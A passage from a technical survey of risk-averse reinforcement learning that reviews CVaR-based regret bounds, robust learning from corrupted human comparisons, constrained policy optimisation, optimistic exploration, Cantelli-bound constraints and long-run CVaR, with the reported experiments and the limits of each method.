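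GOLF needs two more assumptions. Applying the Bellman equation to any candidate for step h + 1 must give one of the candidates for step h. The return must also take only a finite number, n, of values. The bound depends on n because GOLF, unlike UCB-VI, does not use a transition model to pool its data across thresholds.

If rewards are continuous, the agent could round them to a grid of spacing η, which makes n about 1/η. Ignoring other factors, the rounding loss is of order Kη and the learning loss √(K/η). The best choice, η = K^(−1/3), gives a total loss of order K^(2/3) instead of √K, provided the candidates still satisfy the first assumption. GOLF is also computationally inefficient because it has to search the whole set of remaining candidates.

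### Policy gradients

Neural networks usually learn by policy gradients, which adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated return. Because these methods do not explore deliberately, Wang and colleagues start training from thresholds drawn uniformly from the n possible returns, so that training covers all of them.

The sum of the CVaR gaps is then at most n/α times the learner's own bound, plus estimation errors. The factor n appears because training controls the average gap over all thresholds, and the gap at a single threshold can be n times as large. For natural policy gradient, a standard method, with exact value functions, the learner's bound is a constant of order H, so the average gap shrinks like 1/K. This is a convergence result about optimisation and does not include what the agent would lose while estimating those values from experience.

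They tested the approach on a two-step problem at α = 0.25. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Always taking the same action gives a CVaR of 0.5. The best policy gambles only after a 0 and has a CVaR of 0.75. Over ten runs, the optimistic method with UCB-VI averaged 0.75 and natural policy gradient averaged 0.71.

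Three neural-network learners also reached 0.75, but only after about 8,000 steps. At around 2,000 steps they had levelled off at a policy that ignores the first reward. A user who stopped training there could easily mistake this policy for the optimal one.

### Learning from human comparisons

Sometimes nobody can write down the reward, but people can say which of two episodes they prefer. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that learns from such comparisons. A person compares each new episode with the same reference episode, and an adversary may flip up to m of the K answers. The paper assumes that the reward is a linear function of F known features and that a person is more likely to prefer the new episode the higher its reward.

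The agent keeps a set of plausible reward functions and plays the policy with the best CVaR under the most favourable one. To limit the effect of flipped answers, it gives less weight to comparisons about features it knows little about, and fixes each weight before it sees the answer. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and the total reward has a fixed scale, then

regret = Õ( F√(K/α)/κ + Fm/(κα) ).

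Here κ is the smallest slope of the preference probability as a function of the reward difference. It is small if some comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. The agent learns little from such comparisons.

Ordinary uncertainty costs a factor of 1/√α, but a flipped answer costs 1/α. To see why, let W be the uncertainty about an episode's reward and let q be the weight that CVaR gives the episode. The weights average 1 and never exceed 1/α. Up to random fluctuations, the regret is at most

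Σ qW ≤ √(Σ q) × √(Σ qW²) ≤ √K × √(Σ W² / α).

Without flips, the sum of W² grows only logarithmically with K, which gives the rate √(K/α). But a flipped answer may affect only episodes with weight 1/α.

This is a true regret bound, since the sum is over the policies the agent plays. But it handles large state spaces only if the agent knows the transitions, because learning them adds Õ(H(SA + S√(AK))/α), which grows with the number of states. The theorem also assumes that the agent can solve its planning problem exactly.

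Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step problem with nine initial choices, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped answers. After 6,000 episodes with known transitions, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 depending on the attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 when all comparisons had equal weight. A version that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had even lower regret, but its guarantee failed. With 80 flips, its set of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in every run.

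### A limit on the worst steps

Training a neural network under a CVaR limit may produce a policy that is only locally optimal. The available guarantees for such networks cover duality or convergence, and some methods have only experimental support.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, limit the CVaR of a per-step quantity v, such as speed, over all the states that the policy visits, rather than the CVaR of the episode's total. They give the agent the modified reward

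r + λ( d − b − (v − b)^+ / α ),

where λ is the price of exceeding the limit d and b is the threshold. For fixed λ and b, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and they solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used way to train neural-network policies in small steps. An outer loop then raises λ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, and moves b towards the VaR of v.

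The duality theorem shows that there is no duality gap at thresholds b near the best one if, for each of them, some policy meets the limit by some margin. But the search over b is still not convex, and the convergence theorem guarantees only a point where the objective is nearly flat. Reaching a slope of about ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds, and the theorem assumes that PPO comes close enough to the best policy in every round.

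The table shows results on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Each number is an average over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, with the limit | Reward, PPO without a limit | Reward, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
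| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The agent learned to avoid all violations, and in the Button task it gave up almost 90% of the reward to do so. These tasks do not test control of the tail of the cost distribution, because the cost of a step is either 0 or 1. If a share p of steps is unsafe, the CVaR is p/α, up to a maximum of 1, so any limit d below 1 is equivalent to a limit of αd on the average cost per step. The same paper's experiments with speed limits are more informative. In those, the threshold settled at the upper α quantile of the agent's speed, as the CVaR formula predicts.

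### Optimistic exploration with neural networks

A cautious agent may explore so little that it never finds a good safe policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with a short path and a long one. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. At α = 0.05, the short path has a CVaR of 20, so under a CVaR limit of 5 the agent should take the long path.

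The ORAC method extends Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC). It trains several networks to estimate future reward and the distribution of future cost, and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. It adds this disagreement to the reward estimates and subtracts it from the cost estimates, which makes both estimates optimistic. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic reward and a low optimistic CVaR, and gives cost more weight when its CVaR estimate is above the limit.

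| Chance of a guard | Runs in which WCSAC found the long path | Runs in which ORAC found the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

An agent that limited only its expected cost took the short path in every run. Even in this small maze, agents in early tests did not explore the long route enough, so the designers placed a small bonus along it.

The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In a Safety-Gymnasium task with a CVaR limit of 10 at α = 0.25, ORAC had a reward of 32.8 and a CVaR of 10.0, compared with 32.1 and 10.6 for WCSAC. These differences are well within the variation between runs. In a second task at the same α, both methods exceeded the limit, with CVaRs of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. In a simulation of a building's energy use with occasional power cuts, both stayed below the limit of 720, and ORAC had a reward of −1,299, compared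 with −1,418 for WCSAC.

All the evidence for ORAC is experimental. ORAC resembles the optimistic methods that have regret bounds, but it measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. This is not a proven margin of error, because the networks can all be wrong in the same way. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

### Limiting the chance of a high cost

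The method of Tangri and Calliess, called Canary, keeps the probability of a total cost above d at or below α. Its bound is Cantelli's inequality, where μ is the mean of the cost and σ its standard deviation:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), for d > μ.

The right side is at most α when

μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

At α = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is stricter than a CVaR limit because it covers the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. For the delivery robot with damage of 0, 50 or 200, the left side of the condition is about 141 at α = 0.05, while the CVaR is 110. With a limit of 120, this policy satisfies the CVaR condition but violates Canary's.

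To estimate the variance, the agent needs the mean of the squared total cost. If the running total is y and the next cost is c, the square grows by c² + 2yc. Because this increase depends on y, Canary adds the running total to the state.

Tangri and Calliess also quantify their objection that CVaR estimates are unstable at small α. With N episodes, the relative variance of an estimate (its variance divided by the square of the true value) is of order 1/(αN) for the CVaR constraint and 1/(fN) for the Cantelli constraint, where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode has some cost and α = 0.02, the Cantelli estimate has about one-fiftieth of the relative variance of the CVaR estimate.

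This advantage depends on costs not varying too much among the episodes that have any. Suppose the robot's worst collision costs 2,000 instead of 200. Rare collisions then dominate the mean squared cost. The estimates of this mean and of the expected excess above 50, which determines the CVaR at α = 0.05, both have a relative variance of about 49/N. Canary is therefore more stable when costs are frequent and moderate, as with battery use, but not when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

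The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR using a network that estimates the cost distribution. The tasks are a walking robot with a limited battery, navigation around hazards and a small icy grid. The target was a probability of at most 2%, and each method had 30 runs. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Probability of exceeding the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
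|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Walking | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Navigation | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary met the target more often overall but always earned less reward. A policy that meets the CVaR limit exceeds d in at most 2% of episodes. CVaR-CPO exceeded d more often than that in the walking task, so it did not meet its constraint there.

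Canary also has a theorem that bounds how far each update can overshoot the Cantelli condition. The bound is proportional to √ρ/(1 − γ)², where ρ limits how much one update may change the policy and γ is the discount factor for costs. The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The theorem also does not account for estimation errors, and it applies to each update separately, so the violations it permits can add up in proportion to the number of updates.

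### Long-run CVaR from a single run

Some systems never restart, so they have no episode totals. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single step in steady state. If a step is a day, this is the average cost of the worst days, and ten bad days in a row count the same as ten scattered ones. The method uses a table rather than a neural network, and CVaR is the objective rather than a limit.

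The agent learns from one continuous run. After each step, it compares the cost C with a threshold b. If C is above b, it raises b by a small amount times 1 − α. Otherwise, it lowers b by the same amount times α. At α = 0.1, one rise cancels nine falls, so b settles where 10% of costs exceed it. The agent then updates its estimate for the action it took, using b + (C − b)^+/α in place of C, and shifts its policy slightly towards the actions with the lowest estimates.

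The guarantees are asymptotic. The threshold and the action estimates eventually track their correct values for the current policy, even as the policy changes. The policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late in the run. The result for the action estimates requires one state that the system occupies more than half the time under every policy, and the paper's machine-replacement experiment violates this condition.

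In a two-state example that meets all the conditions, the agent identified the best actions in all 30 runs of a million steps. Those actions have a CVaR of 0.73, but the agent's policy still averaged 0.81 because it continued to explore. The exploration rate in this example falls only like t^(−0.1) after t steps. Once the agent has identified the best actions, its policy approaches the optimum at that rate, so the accumulated loss may grow like t^0.9. This is not a regret bound, because no theorem bounds how long the identification takes.

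*Burning RED* (2024) gives an earlier method with a stronger convergence theorem, in which the estimates reach the optimal long-run CVaR rather than a local optimum. In experiments by Wang, Cao and colleagues, however, it had larger average CVaR gaps than their method. Its theorem also requires the agent to keep updating all state-action pairs at comparable rates. In a single run, the agent must therefore keep taking bad actions at a constant rate, so its regret will usually grow in proportion to the number of steps.
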